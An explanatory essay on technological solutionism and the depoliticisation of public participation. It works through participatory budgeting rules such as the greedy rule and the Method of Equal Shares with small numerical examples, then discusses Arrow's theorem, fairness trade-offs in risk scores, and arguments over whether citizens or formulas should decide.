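# Technological solutionism and the depoliticisation of public participation

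## What do technological solutionism and depoliticisation mean?

Technological solutionism is the habit of treating a social or political question as a technical problem with a computable answer, without first asking whether it is one. Depoliticisation means moving an issue out of public dispute and choice, for example when officials present it as a matter for experts. Critics of digital government connect the two ideas to public participation, the organised ways citizens influence public decisions between elections. They fear that a city may keep holding consultations and votes while the questions residents think they are deciding are settled by software.

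The decisions at stake are normative, meaning that they depend on which values or interests come first as well as on facts. Engineers can work out how much weight a bridge will bear, but people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the city should spend its money on the bridge or on a clinic.

### From the technological fix to solutionism

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, coined the phrase "technological fix" in the 1960s for inventions that help with mainly social problems, as he recalled in a passage reprinted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) offered the intra-uterine device, safer cars and desalinated sea water as ways to avoid the slow work of persuading people to behave differently. He conceded that such fixes tend to replace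 one social problem with another and would never make persuasion and law unnecessary.

In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), Evgeny Morozov, a Belarus-born writer on technology, used "solutionism" for the ideology that recasts complex social situations as problems with "definite, computable solutions", or as processes that the right algorithm can easily optimise. He took the word from architecture and urban planning, where it meant an unhealthy taste for monumental and narrow-minded answers, and he called it "unabashedly pejorative". People do not describe their own projects as solutionist, so the word needs a definition that a fair-minded defender of technology could accept. One such definition is treating something as a technical problem before asking whether it is one. A transport department that uses software to timetable buses, after the council has decided which districts need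 them most, is solving a technical problem. The same department is being solutionist if it lets the software pick the districts because nobody noticed that there was a decision to make.

Morozov argues that solutionists presume a problem when they ought to investigate it. Borrowing a phrase from the design theorist Michael Dobbins, he says they reach "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked". They skip problem framing, which means choosing what the problem is, whose problem it is and which options count. Weinberg had noticed something similar but thought it helpful. He doubted that anyone would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available as a neat way to end it. Morozov's example is the online university course. A start-up that gets hundreds of thousands of students to grade each other's work can spread facts cheaply. But if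 education means learning to think critically, the start-up has solved a different problem and still calls it education, and cost-conscious administrators may then lose interest in slower, more expensive reforms.

He also doubts that everything solutionists try to fix is a problem. Inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity are often "virtues in disguise", in politics as in private life. A vaguely worded law may let two parties that disagree about its purpose both vote for it, and a slow planning procedure gives neighbours time to find out what is going on. Software that made the wording exact and the procedure quick would remove these benefits.

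Morozov recognises that his critique sounds like an old argument against reform of any kind. The social theorist Albert Hirschman sorted reactionary objections into three types: a reform will make matters worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger earlier gains (jeopardy). Morozov admits to using all three, but says that he does not advocate inaction and that many of the problems solutionists take up, including climate change and obesity, are real and pressing. But urgency does not make any particular technical remedy legitimate, and each problem can be described in more than one way. He also points out that his predecessors came from across the political spectrum, from Ivan Illich, the critic of professional schooling and medicine, to Friedrich Hayek, the opponent of central planning.

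This clears him of defending the status quo. It is less help in applying the idea, because it gives no way to tell a useful inefficiency from an ordinary one. A landowner who profits from a slow planning system can call its slowness a virtue too.

### The quarrel over algorithmic regulation

A more concrete target was the programme of Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher and investor. O'Reilly apparently coined the term "algorithmic regulation" in a 2011 post about mortgage relief, which Tim McCormick later reprinted on his website. The US government had set aside $7.6 billion for states to help homeowners avoid foreclosure. Eighteen months later, about 7,500 homeowners had received money, and banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. O'Reilly thought the government should have set a number of mortgages to relieve, left the banks to reach it, and spent its effort on testing outcomes.

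He developed the idea in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter in *Beyond Transparency* (2013). He argued that a good system of regulation needs a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether that outcome is being achieved, algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive, and periodic checks that the algorithms themselves are correct. Aeroplane autopilots, spam filters and credit card fraud checks already work this way. Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* (2018) later gave the term a similar scholarly definition, as decision systems that manage risk or alter behaviour in a domain by continually computing knowledge from the data that domain produces.

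O'Reilly did leave a place for politics. He argued that laws should state goals, rights, outcomes, authorities and limits, and should be broad enough to last. The detailed regulations beneath them should be more like a programmer's code, with officials updating them whenever the results disappoint.

In 2014, Morozov objected that agreeing on an outcome does not settle how to reach it. O'Reilly had praised ride services whose passengers rate their drivers, because poor drivers drop out and customers get a better ride than licensing rules ever gave them. In a New Yorker essay that October, excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, Morozov mocked this arrangement by asking why the law should forbid drivers to dump sandwich wrappers on the back seat if a one-star rating will punish them. Suppose both methods keep taxis equally clean. Under a licensing law,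 a public body has to write down the offence and can hear the driver's side, whereas under ratings a driver may lose their living because of strangers' opinions, with no rule to point to and perhaps nobody to appeal to. Comparing only the cleanliness of the taxis would miss this loss. *Algorithmic governance*, a survey article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, likewise criticises O'Reilly for praising efficiency and overlooking the depoliticisation that comes with handing highly contested issues to technical systems.

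McCormick had raised a different difficulty on Twitter in February 2014, about the goals themselves. He cited the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 used the name "wicked problems" for policy problems on which people's values conflict. He asked whether such problems rule out any "deep understanding of the desired outcome". O'Reilly replied that a technique that cannot solve every problem may still be the best one for some. This is a fair answer, but it concedes a lot, because it limits algorithmic regulation to matters on which people already agree. McCormick then asked what the goal would be for housing policy in San Francisco, where tenants might want lower rents, owners rising values and commuters more building.

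In the chapter, O'Reilly acknowledged the risks of privacy invasion and "mission creep", in which officials collect data for one purpose and use them for another. He wanted auditable data and regular checks against the original goal. These measures protect against a system that misses its target or is used beyond its original purpose, but they do not help a citizen who objects to the target.

O'Reilly's best example from government was the central bank. He wrote that its desired outcomes are clear, it reports on them in public, and most people accept that it should adjust the money supply as it sees fit. The central bank is also political scientists' standard example of depoliticisation.

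### Three forms of depoliticisation

Governments in most capitalist countries handed control of interest rates to independent central banks in the 1990s. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) traces the reasoning behind this to economists and public choice theorists of the 1970s, who held that politicians would stimulate the economy before elections and leave inflation for afterwards. Peter Burnham, whose 2001 definition of depoliticisation started much of the later research, saw this delegation as a form of statecraft in which ministers place "at one remove the political character of decision-making" and so escape blame for unpopular results. Both accounts may be true, since delegation may lower inflation and also protect ministers.

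The British political scientists Matthew Flinders and Matt Wood wanted a wider concept of depoliticisation. In the opening article of *Policy & Politics*' *April 2014 Special Issue*, they described it as "the narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics". *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, Wood's summary of their work, explains that depoliticisation reduces choice and agency over matters of public concern, and distinguishes three forms.

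Governmental depoliticisation happens when ministers pass a decision to technocrats or to an arm's-length agency, such as the central bank. Societal depoliticisation happens when people stop talking about an issue, even if the law and institutions stay the same. If parties and newspapers stopped discussing who should pay for the care of the old, families would go on paying, and each would see the cost as a private misfortune. Discursive depoliticisation can happen while an issue is still being widely debated. Wood gives the example of immigration, which everyone may be discussing, but if the only policy anyone mentions is to limit it as far as possible, the debate offers no alternatives to choose from. Describing austerity as natural or inevitable has the same effect.

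An issue can be depoliticised in one form but not another. Wood's example is fertility treatment, which a government may keep at arm's length, depoliticising it in the governmental sense, while the public argues about it fiercely. The return of an issue to public dispute is called repoliticisation. Wamsley reads the recent rise of populist parties as partly that, a backlash against the policies that governments of the 1990s and 2000s had left to experts. Research also suggests that depoliticisation seldom removes politics from a decision. Flinders and Jim Buller called it "arena shifting", because the politics moves to where fewer people can see it, and Burnham found that policymakers may keep considerable control over what they have officially given away.

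Burnham thinks the wider concept takes in too much, which is partly right. If it covers handing over a decision, no longer talking about it and discussing it in the wrong terms, a determined critic can find depoliticisation nearly anywhere, so anyone who makes the accusation ought to say which form they mean. Software used in public decisions could plausibly produce two of these forms at once. It can take over a decision as an agency would, and its numbers can make the result look like a fact about the world, helped by what danah boyd and Kate Crawford called an "aura of objectivity and truth", a phrase repeated in *Algorithmic governance*.

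### Habermas on technical and practical questions

Much of this argument is older than the internet. In 1968 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom researchers have since named an AI mediator, gave a lecture at a summer school in Yugoslavia. Habermas (1968), in *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, distinguishes technical questions from practical ones. Technical questions concern the best means to a goal that somebody has already set. Practical questions concern the norms of life in common, which people can support or reject for good reasons. ("Practical" has its philosophical sense here, to do with how one should act.)

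Habermas thought that governments in the capitalist countries had come to see their job as preventing crises and keeping the economy growing. This turned politics into a series of technical tasks that did not depend on public discussion. Discussion could even threaten the system, because citizens might begin to question the arrangements that made the tasks look merely technical. The state therefore needed a depoliticised population and a justification that the population would accept, which science and technology supplied. Growth seemed to depend on technical progress, which seemed to follow its own laws and leave government little to do but adapt. Democracy shrank to an occasional vote on which leaders should run the administration. Habermas called this outlook technocratic consciousness. He did not expect it to be stable, and thought the system was most vulnerable in the public sphere,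 which it had emptied of political debate.

Habermas's distinction is useful but flawed. If technical questions are about means and practical questions are about goals, O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation seems to draw the line in the right place, leaving goals to the legislature and means to the algorithm. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objected that social values shape the choice of means as well as ends, so a critic who treats technical reasoning as neutral cannot examine the biases in a design. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, partly defends Habermas, arguing that the mistake was to equate technology with pure means-to-end reasoning. Without that equation, one can accept that human beings have always made tools to control their surroundings and still ask whose interests a particular tool serves. The taxi ratings support Feenberg's objection,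 since the dispute there was about the means.

### The main forms of public participation

In a consultation, a public body publishes a proposal and invites comments in writing, online or at a public hearing. Anyone may take part, but participants are rarely typical of the population. In participatory budgeting, residents propose and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Brazil was an international model for it in the 1990s and 2000s, but Sousa, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities*, report a significant decline there since. A citizens' assembly is a kind of minipublic, which is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on a public question, meaning that they give each other reasons and may change their minds before deciding. An assembly normally ends with written recommendations.

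These forms produce different things, so AI could take over a different task in each. It could read the comments in a consultation, sift the proposals in a participatory budget, or put the group's view into words in an assembly. Sousa and colleagues see good uses for AI in all of these tasks, and in translation, plain-language explanation and simulating a policy's effects. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can classify, summarise and write it, have made much of this work cheap.

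Participation often gives citizens less power than the word suggests. Most participatory processes are only advisory. In São Paulo, the subject of Sousa and colleagues' case study, the city may decline proposals that residents have voted for. Some processes are participation-washing, meaning that they are used to make a decision already taken look democratic. *Depoliticisation, governance and political participation*, a chapter in the book *Tracing the Political* (2015), argues that traditional forms of participation have shrunk while new ones have emerged, and that depoliticisation and repoliticisation are happening at the same time. A fair test of automation therefore has to compare it with the process the city ran before, which may have been a poorly attended hearing that changed nothing.

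### The claim in four links

Sousa and colleagues warn of a tendency to automate normative decisions, which they say cannot be reduced to mathematical solutions because they involve "values, conflicts, and collective deliberation". Citing Morozov's book, they call technological solutionism a real risk that may lead to the depoliticisation of participatory processes. They did not test this warning, because their study was about what a city government must be able to do to use AI well.

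A good deal of causal argument is folded into those two sentences. Laid out in order, it runs:

1. Officials or designers recast a question about values as a technical one.
2. The choice between values moves into the design of a system.
3. Participants lose control over that choice.
4. Public conflict over it fades.

Suppose a city lets residents vote on street repairs. Which neighbourhoods should come first is a question about fairness, but an official asks instead which repairs will prevent the most complaints per unit of money. A contractor makes this the software's objective function, the quantity it is designed to maximise or minimise, and the software draws up the list residents vote on. Poor districts hardly appear on the list, because people there complain to the city less often. After a few years, residents no longer argue about which neighbourhoods should come first, because the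 ballot lists only streets.

This account is coherent, but each step in it can be true or false independently of the others. Officials may describe a choice between a bridge and a clinic as a matter of cost-benefit analysis, but if the council ignores the analysis and votes as it pleases, the decision has not moved into any system. Or a formula may determine the choice, using weights that residents set themselves and can revise next year. Residents have then kept control, and may have gained some if the list of projects used to be drawn up in a private meeting. Much depends on contestability, the practical ability of those affected to challenge a decision, or the system behind it, and have it changed.

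The claim that conflict fades when people lose control over a decision is the least secure step in the argument. Wood's example of fertility treatment and Wamsley's account of populism both suggest that such a loss can make people fight harder. *Algorithmic governance* describes how scoring systems for the risk of unemployment set off public controversy in Austria and Poland, partly because a program has to state assumptions that a caseworker can leave unspoken. The survey adds that such controversy may be short-lived, since people eventually take infrastructure for granted.

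Conflict can also fade for reasons unrelated to software. Residents may have got what they wanted, found that their votes never counted for much, or come to see the decision as legitimate, meaning they see reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. A drop in turnout or objections fits all of these explanations equally well.

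## Why can a decision about values not be settled by optimisation alone?

The claim that automation can depoliticise participation assumes that some public questions have no technical answer. Sousa and colleagues state this assumption without arguing for it, and a sceptic could fairly doubt it. Software can compare thousands of projects in seconds, and with good enough data on what residents want, it might seem able to work out what a city should do. A very small example is the best test, because a failure to find an answer cannot be blamed on missing data or slow computers.

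### Ten voters and a budget of 100

Ten residents vote on how to spend a budget of 100. Every project costs 20, so the city can afford five. Six of the voters approve five A projects, such as cycle paths. The other four, who live in a poorer district, approve five B projects, such as playground repairs. Nobody approves anything on the other group's list, everybody votes honestly, and nobody disputes the costs.

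Most cities that hold such votes fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. Computer scientists call this the greedy rule. Each cycle path has six votes and each playground repair has four, so the city builds five cycle paths and repairs no playgrounds.

The Method of Equal Shares, a newer rule, divides the budget equally among the voters. Each voter's share can pay only for projects that voter approved (*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*). A project wins only if its supporters can cover its cost together, splitting it as equally as they can. Here each voter has 10 to spend. The six A voters pay 3.33 each for each cycle path and can afford three, while the four B voters pay 5 each for each playground and can afford two.

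A city that wants to help its poorer district might instead keep the greedy rule but count each B voter twice. Each B project then scores eight and each A project six, so the city repairs five playgrounds and builds no cycle paths.

| Rule | Projects funded | Approvals served | Voters who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes first | 5 A, 0 B | 30 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 3 A, 2 B | 26 | 0 |
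| Most votes first, B voters count double | 0 A, 5 B | 20 | 6 |

The number of approvals served is the number of funded projects each voter approved, added up across all voters. Under equal shares, six voters get three projects each and four get two, which makes 26.

People can defend each of these results in good faith. The greedy rule serves the most approvals and treats every ballot alike. Equal shares funds something for everyone. Double counting sends the money where the need is greatest, and early participatory budgets did something similar. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) summarises studies of the Brazilian ones, which found that they moved money towards poorer districts and basic services. Each rule also has a consequence that is awkward for its supporters. Under the greedy rule, the same six people could win everything every year. Double counting gives the majority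 nothing. Equal shares gives each poorer voter fewer projects than each richer voter, because the poorer group is smaller.

More mathematics does not resolve the deadlock. Baychkov, Brill and Utke (2026), in *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting*, state a guarantee that equal shares always meets. For any group of voters and any unfunded project they all approve, at least one member must already have approved winning projects whose cost, added to that of the unfunded project, exceeds the group's proportional share of the budget. The B voters' share is 40. Under the greedy rule none of the projects they approve is funded, and adding one playground would bring each B voter's total to only 20, so the guarantee fails. Of all the ways to fund five projects here, only three A and two B satisfies it. A mathematician can therefore prove that equal shares is proportional, but the proof does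 not show that a budget ought to be proportional.

### Where the choices come in

Before running an optimisation, someone has to supply a list of options, a measure of how good they are, weights, constraints and a rule for combining people's preferences. The ten-voter example needed all of these, and each involved a choice about values.

Software can pick only from the options it receives. If officials had struck four of the B projects off the ballot as impractical, the B voters could have won at most one playground under any rule. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that residents of the Swiss town of Aarau submitted more than 161 ideas for a participatory budget in 2023, and 33 reached the ballot. Some of the others were probably duplicates or unworkable, but somebody had to judge that, and no later calculation could restore an idea that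 had been removed.

Optimisation needs a measure that turns what people want into numbers, and the choice of measure can change which outcome is best. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* works through a case with 11 voters and a budget of €1,100. The greedy rule funds a bike path (€700, seven votes) and an outdoor gym (€400, six votes). Equal shares funds the bike path, a playground (€200, four votes) and a children's library (€100, three votes). Equal shares is ahead by 14 to 13 if every approval of a funded project counts the same. If each approval counts in proportion to the project's cost, which is how Baychkov and colleagues measure voters' satisfaction, the greedy rule is ahead by 7,300 to 6,000. The second measure assumes that a supporter gains seven times as much from the bike path as from the library, while the first assumes that the gains are equal, and nobody asked the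 voters which they meant.

The design of a ballot also affects the preferences it records. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, had 180 students in Zurich vote six times on the same 24 fictional projects, using a different kind of ballot each time. When students had only five points to distribute, the median student gave 60% of them to projects in the district they identified with. Students spread their support more widely when they could simply approve projects. When a city chooses between these ballots, it therefore partly decides how strongly its residents will appear to favour their own districts.

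Weights are the most obvious value choice. Counting everyone once is also a weighting, though it is easy to overlook. In the example, the B projects overtake the A projects once a B vote counts for more than 1.5, which brings each B project's total above six. At a weight of 1.4 the city builds five cycle paths, and at 1.6 it repairs five playgrounds. Officials could learn from research how much a playground helps children in each district, but not how much more a benefit should count because it goes to a poor family.

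Some constraints are facts, such as the city having 100 to spend, but others are commitments. If the city kept the greedy rule but allowed at most three projects of one kind, it would fund three A and two B, exactly as equal shares does, even though nobody had mentioned proportionality. Constraints also rule out trade-offs that weights would allow. If every district must get at least one project, each gets one however many people would prefer something else. Aarau required each voter to spread ten points over at least three projects, which Pournaras says was meant to stop people from putting all their points on one. This reduced the influence of residents who cared about only one project.

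The last choice is the rule for combining preferences. For the ten voters, the greedy rule gives the highest sum of approvals served. If the city instead multiplies together the number of projects each voter gets, any result that leaves someone with nothing scores zero, and the best result is three A and two B. Unlike adding, multiplying does not let a large gain for some voters make up for others getting nothing.

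Even the rule for spending leftover money can affect which projects are funded. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that in real elections equal shares on its own allocates only 45% of the budget on average, because many voters hold shares too small to pay for anything they like. Cities therefore add a completion rule to use up the rest. Suppose our city runs equal shares but gives each B voter twice the share of an A voter. The A voters then hold about 43 and buy two cycle paths, the B voters hold about 57 and buy two playgrounds, and 20 remains. The last project is a cycle path if the completion rule uses the plain vote count, but a playground if it uses the weighted count. A programmer could easily choose one of these counts without noticing that this was a decision.

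### Equal shares in real cities

Cities have begun to make these choices deliberately. In April 2023 Wieliczka, a town in southern Poland, became the first to use the Method of Equal Shares. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that 6,586 residents chose among 64 environmental projects and that 30 projects shared one million złoty. Eighteen per cent of voters got none of the projects they had voted for. On the same ballots, the greedy rule would have left 28% with none and funded no projects in the southern part of the municipality. The average voter got 1.61 of their chosen projects, compared with 1.47 under the greedy rule.

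Some of the people who did this analysis had developed the method, and they compared the real result with one from a counting rule that nobody had voted under. Residents and campaigners might have behaved differently if they had known that only the biggest vote totals would win. The comparison is still informative about how much the result depends on the counting rule, because the ballots are identical.

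Aarau and the Polish town of Świecie followed later in 2023, and *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) adds Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands. These are modest experiments. Aarau had 50,000 Swiss francs to distribute, and the two Polish towns had about a million złoty each, according to *Election Results* on the method's website. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects in Aarau, ten more than the greedy rule would have, but that the winning projects tend to be less popular.

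*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) found the same tension in 35 votes held between 2019 and 2022. Equal shares gave more equal results but lowered average satisfaction, and the study concluded that the better rule depends on the aims of the vote. In Wieliczka, by contrast, average satisfaction rose. Part of the difference may come from how satisfaction was measured, because the Wieliczka analysis counted projects, while the Amsterdam study compared equal shares with a rule that aims to maximise spending on projects people approve.

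Evidence can still narrow a disagreement about which rule to use, though it will not always end it. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, ran four experimental votes with 1,800 participants and found that the greedy rule's results changed a good deal with the ballot format and the number of people who took part. Equal-shares results stayed very stable even when most people did not vote. Someone who cares only about serving the most approvals might reasonably reconsider the greedy rule, because a rule whose results change with turnout is a poor guide to what the whole population wants.

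### Four arguments against a single right answer

Pournaras mentions in passing that no voting system can meet a complete set of fairness conditions. The economist Kenneth Arrow published this result in 1951, and people often cite it as proof that there is no such thing as the will of the people. What he proved is narrower. Suppose that at least two voters each rank at least three options. Arrow looked for a rule that would turn their rankings into one consistent ranking for the group, so that if the group puts a clinic above a bridge and the bridge above a park, it also puts the clinic above the park. He wanted the rule to meet four conditions:

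- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how voters order those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always become the group's preferences.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one third of a town ranks the clinic first, the bridge second and the park third. Another third ranks them bridge, park, clinic, and the rest rank them park, clinic, bridge. Two thirds then prefer the clinic to the bridge, two thirds prefer the bridge to the park, and two thirds prefer the park to the clinic. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

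Arrow did not prove that all voting rules are equally bad or that every group has circular preferences. The ten voters in the example only sort projects into those they approve and those they do not. If all ballots take that form, counting approvals meets every one of Arrow's other conditions, so his theorem does not explain their disagreement. The majority is consistent, and the minority still has a complaint. A city can also avoid the theorem by asking how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, but then somebody has to decide how one person's strength of feeling compares with another's. No future AI system will find a loophole in the proof. It could help a city gather richer information than rankings, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh that information.

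Rittel and Webber, whom McCormick cited against O'Reilly, drew on the experience of planners to contrast "wicked" problems with "tame" ones, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, where the solver can tell when the job is done. A wicked problem has no definitive description, because any account of what is wrong already favours one remedy. Someone who explains street crime by a lack of police and someone who explains it by a lack of jobs will write different specifications. A wicked problem also has no natural stopping point, and its answers are better or worse rather than true or false. Planners cannot practise first, since a motorway through a neighbourhood changes the place permanently.

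The account of wicked problems is a persuasive description, but it is not a proof like Arrow's. Wickedness seems to come in degrees. Once a council has agreed which districts come first, routing the repair crews is a tame problem that software solves well. Better simulation should make it easier to test a motorway before building it. A planner would then know more about the noise, journey times and demolished homes, but would still need to decide how much each matters.

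That difficulty is sharper if some values share no common scale, which philosophers call incommensurability. A council may be unable to say that the clinic is better or worse than the bridge. If the two were equally good, a tiny improvement to the clinic, such as one more bench in the waiting room, would make it the better choice. If the council still cannot say which is better after that improvement, the two were never equal. Numerical scores cannot represent this situation, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An optimiser that scores both projects will therefore always produce a ranking, even if none exists.

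The argument for incommensurability is weaker than it first appears, because the council may only be unsure which project is better, and more information might settle the question. People also make such choices constantly, and officials put money values on safety and travellers' time because they have limited budgets. So incommensurability does not make comparison impossible or cost-benefit analysis useless. If it exists, people must decide how much a clinic is worth relative to a bridge, because there is no correct rate to discover.

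The conflict between fairness measures is the most firmly proven, and it concerns software that governments use. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that similar shares of high-scoring defendants in both groups went on to reoffend, so a high score meant much the same for each, and both claims could be true. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such measures generally cannot all be satisfied at once if the groups' base rates (the proportions who reoffend) differ.

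Take two groups of 100 people. In one, 50 will reoffend, and in the other, 20 will. Suppose the score catches 80% of future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it must flag 50 people, 40 of them rightly and ten wrongly. Ten of the 50 people who would have stayed out of trouble therefore get a false alarm, which is 20%. In the second group it flags 20 people, 16 rightly and four wrongly, and the false alarms fall on four people out of 80, or 5%. In general,

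false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c,

where p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who do reoffend and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. If v and c are the same for both groups and p is not, the false alarm rates have to differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

The result does not show that every risk score is unfair, nor does it show which measure a court should care about. A court can equalise the false alarm rates if it accepts that a high score will mean different things for different groups. The proof takes the base rates as given, although recorded reoffending depends partly on where the police patrol. Unlike the conflict in Arrow's theorem, this one shrinks as prediction improves. If v and c both rise to 98%, the false alarm rates fall to 2% and 0.5%, and the gap narrows from 15 percentage points to 1.5.

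### Accuracy and authority

These four arguments show that somebody has to choose between reasonable standards, but they do not show that it should be citizens rather than a minister, a judge or the programmer. Critics of solutionism often fail to separate two claims. The first is that the right answer is hard to compute because the data are poor or the context is subtle, and better AI weakens this claim. The second is that the decision belongs to the citizens whatever the right answer is, and better AI does not affect this claim.

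The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that algorithms need clear categories and well-defined problems, whereas politics deals with ambiguous situations that people interpret differently. This claim about what algorithms can do has dated quickly, because it fits software that follows fixed rules much better than today's LLMs, which cope reasonably well with vague complaints and half-finished proposals.

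Innerarity also writes that democracy exists "because of not knowing". When the experts have finished and the best course is still unclear, he thinks laypeople should have the last word. This argument would give citizens less of a claim to decide each time somebody learned more. His other argument avoids this problem by holding that democracy's legitimacy comes from the people having authorised its decisions, not from the decisions being good, though he also thinks they are often better than those of its rivals. On this view, even a perfect prediction of how residents would vote, perhaps from a simulation of them, would not replace their vote. In a later interview, Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, Innerarity rejects the promise of a "democracy of recommendations" that would govern more effectively than the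 ballot box and public debate.

A decision can be authorised and still leave citizens little say in it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont says that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, accept the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. She accepts that citizens must often defer to others, but she objects to blind deference, where people must accept a decision without any chance to examine or contest it. She finds blind deference in some common ideas about democracy, such as that losers should simply accept whatever the majority wants, or that citizens should leave matters to experts or to a minipublic that most of them did not sit on.

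Nardine Alnemr, a scholar of deliberative democracy, adds algorithms to the list and calls this the "algocratic shortcut". It resembles deference to experts, but people tend to regard software as neutral and free of human bias, so officials feel less need to give reasons. Citizens then lose both influence over the decision and the explanation they would need to object to it.

Lafont's test is useful because it does not rule out all formulas. A published formula that residents can question may not demand blind deference, though a hand count of paper ballots can. The political theorist Robert Goodin replied that some blind deference is tolerable and that the important question is how much a system requires. This seems right, at least for small matters, since few people want to examine the reasons for every pothole repair.

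Other philosophers reject the claim about authority. They hold that nobody has a basic right to power over other people, and that a way of making decisions is justified only by its results. Jason Brennan argues that people affected by an election are entitled to competent voters, just as a defendant is entitled to competent jurors. On this view, if a formula reliably chose better than the residents did, anyone harmed by the residents' choice would have a serious complaint.

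To say which rule has the best results for the ten voters, Brennan's supporters would have to decide whether serving 30 approvals is better than serving 26 with nobody left out, or 20 that all go to the poorer district, but this is what the residents disagree about. The argument is much stronger where nearly everyone wants the same result. If fewer people would drown under one way of controlling flood pumps than under another, few residents would insist on a vote, and cities already leave such matters to engineers.

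Disagreement does not prove that every answer is equally good, either. If the six A voters closed the only clinic that serves the other four, many people would call that wrong even if the vote was fair, and constitutions protect some rights from majorities for this reason. So the claim that decisions belong to the citizens has to be limited to choices that respect everyone's basic rights. Within that limit, its defenders argue that knowing best does not give someone the right to decide. A doctor may know better than a patient how the patient should live and still have no right to give orders. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". The claim rests on the moral judgement that people who must live together under a decision have equal standing in making it, and no study could confirm that judgement.

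It also allows more automation than critics sometimes suppose. Citizens can let a formula make a decision, as they let a counting rule settle an election, provided they know roughly what they have agreed to and can take the decision back.

### What a formula can bring into the open

Defenders of formulas can reply to their critics that every decision about money implies weights, whether or not anybody writes them down. A council that looks at the ten ballots and funds five playgrounds without a formula has acted as though a B vote were worth at least one and a half A votes. A council that turns down a safer junction has put an upper limit on what it will pay to prevent an accident. Officials seldom state these weights, which makes them hard for residents to dispute. Once the weights are in a formula, residents can argue about them, as patients and doctors did for years over the allocation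 of donated kidneys.

There is also no alternative that avoids formulas. Pournaras points out that voting itself gives power to a voting method, because voters accept the options, the ballot and the way of counting. The greedy rule is so familiar that people overlook that it is a rule.

Wieliczka is an example of this openness. Flis and colleagues explained publicly why particular projects had lost. An outdoor classroom, for instance, cost 50,000 złoty, but its supporters had spent much of their money on other projects they liked and had 49,998 left between them. Its backers may well have been furious, but they could see exactly why it lost, and most people learn less than that when a committee rejects their proposal.

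Winterthur is a stronger case because residents there set the weights. Each year the city's Kultur Komitee, which a private foundation set up, brings together about 40 residents chosen by lot to fund cultural projects. Yang and Scheurer describe how, in 2025, 38 residents agreed on eight "impact fields", or things they wanted the money to achieve, and decided how much each should count. They judged 121 proposals in groups against these fields and then voted individually. Software based on equal shares converted the group judgements and the individual votes into spending power and allocated 378,901 francs to 43 projects. For each project it printed a "voting receipt" showing how much support came from individuals and how much from the fields. The software applied a choice between values that the participants controlled, though they worked within a structure largely designed by the researchers,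 who also wrote the account.

Baychkov and colleagues propose mixed rules, which use the greedy rule for part of the budget and equal shares for the rest. If the city uses the greedy rule for 80 of the 100 in our example, it builds four cycle paths, and the remaining 20 can go to a playground. That serves 28 approvals, halfway between the totals under the two pure rules. Residents could vote on how to split the budget between the rules without any training in mathematics.

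A city that published only the 60:40 split between the greedy rule and equal shares would reveal one value choice but hide another, which is whether equal shares takes account of what voters have already won. Suppose the greedy rule spends 60 on three cycle paths. If equal shares then divides the other 40 equally among all ten voters, the A voters can buy a fourth cycle path and the B voters cannot afford anything. If it first charges the A voters for what they have already won, the B voters get two playgrounds. Baychkov and colleagues discuss this problem at length.

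Openness also depends on people understanding what they see. When Yang and colleagues explained both methods to a group of their students, 87% said they understood the greedy rule well, but only 49% said so of equal shares. Across the whole experiment, 87% nevertheless rated equal shares as fairer. The ratings also depended on what the researchers showed. Students rated the greedy rule slightly fairer when they saw how many of each voter's chosen projects were funded, and less fair when they saw how the money was spread across districts. A city that publishes only one of these charts influences how people judge its rule.

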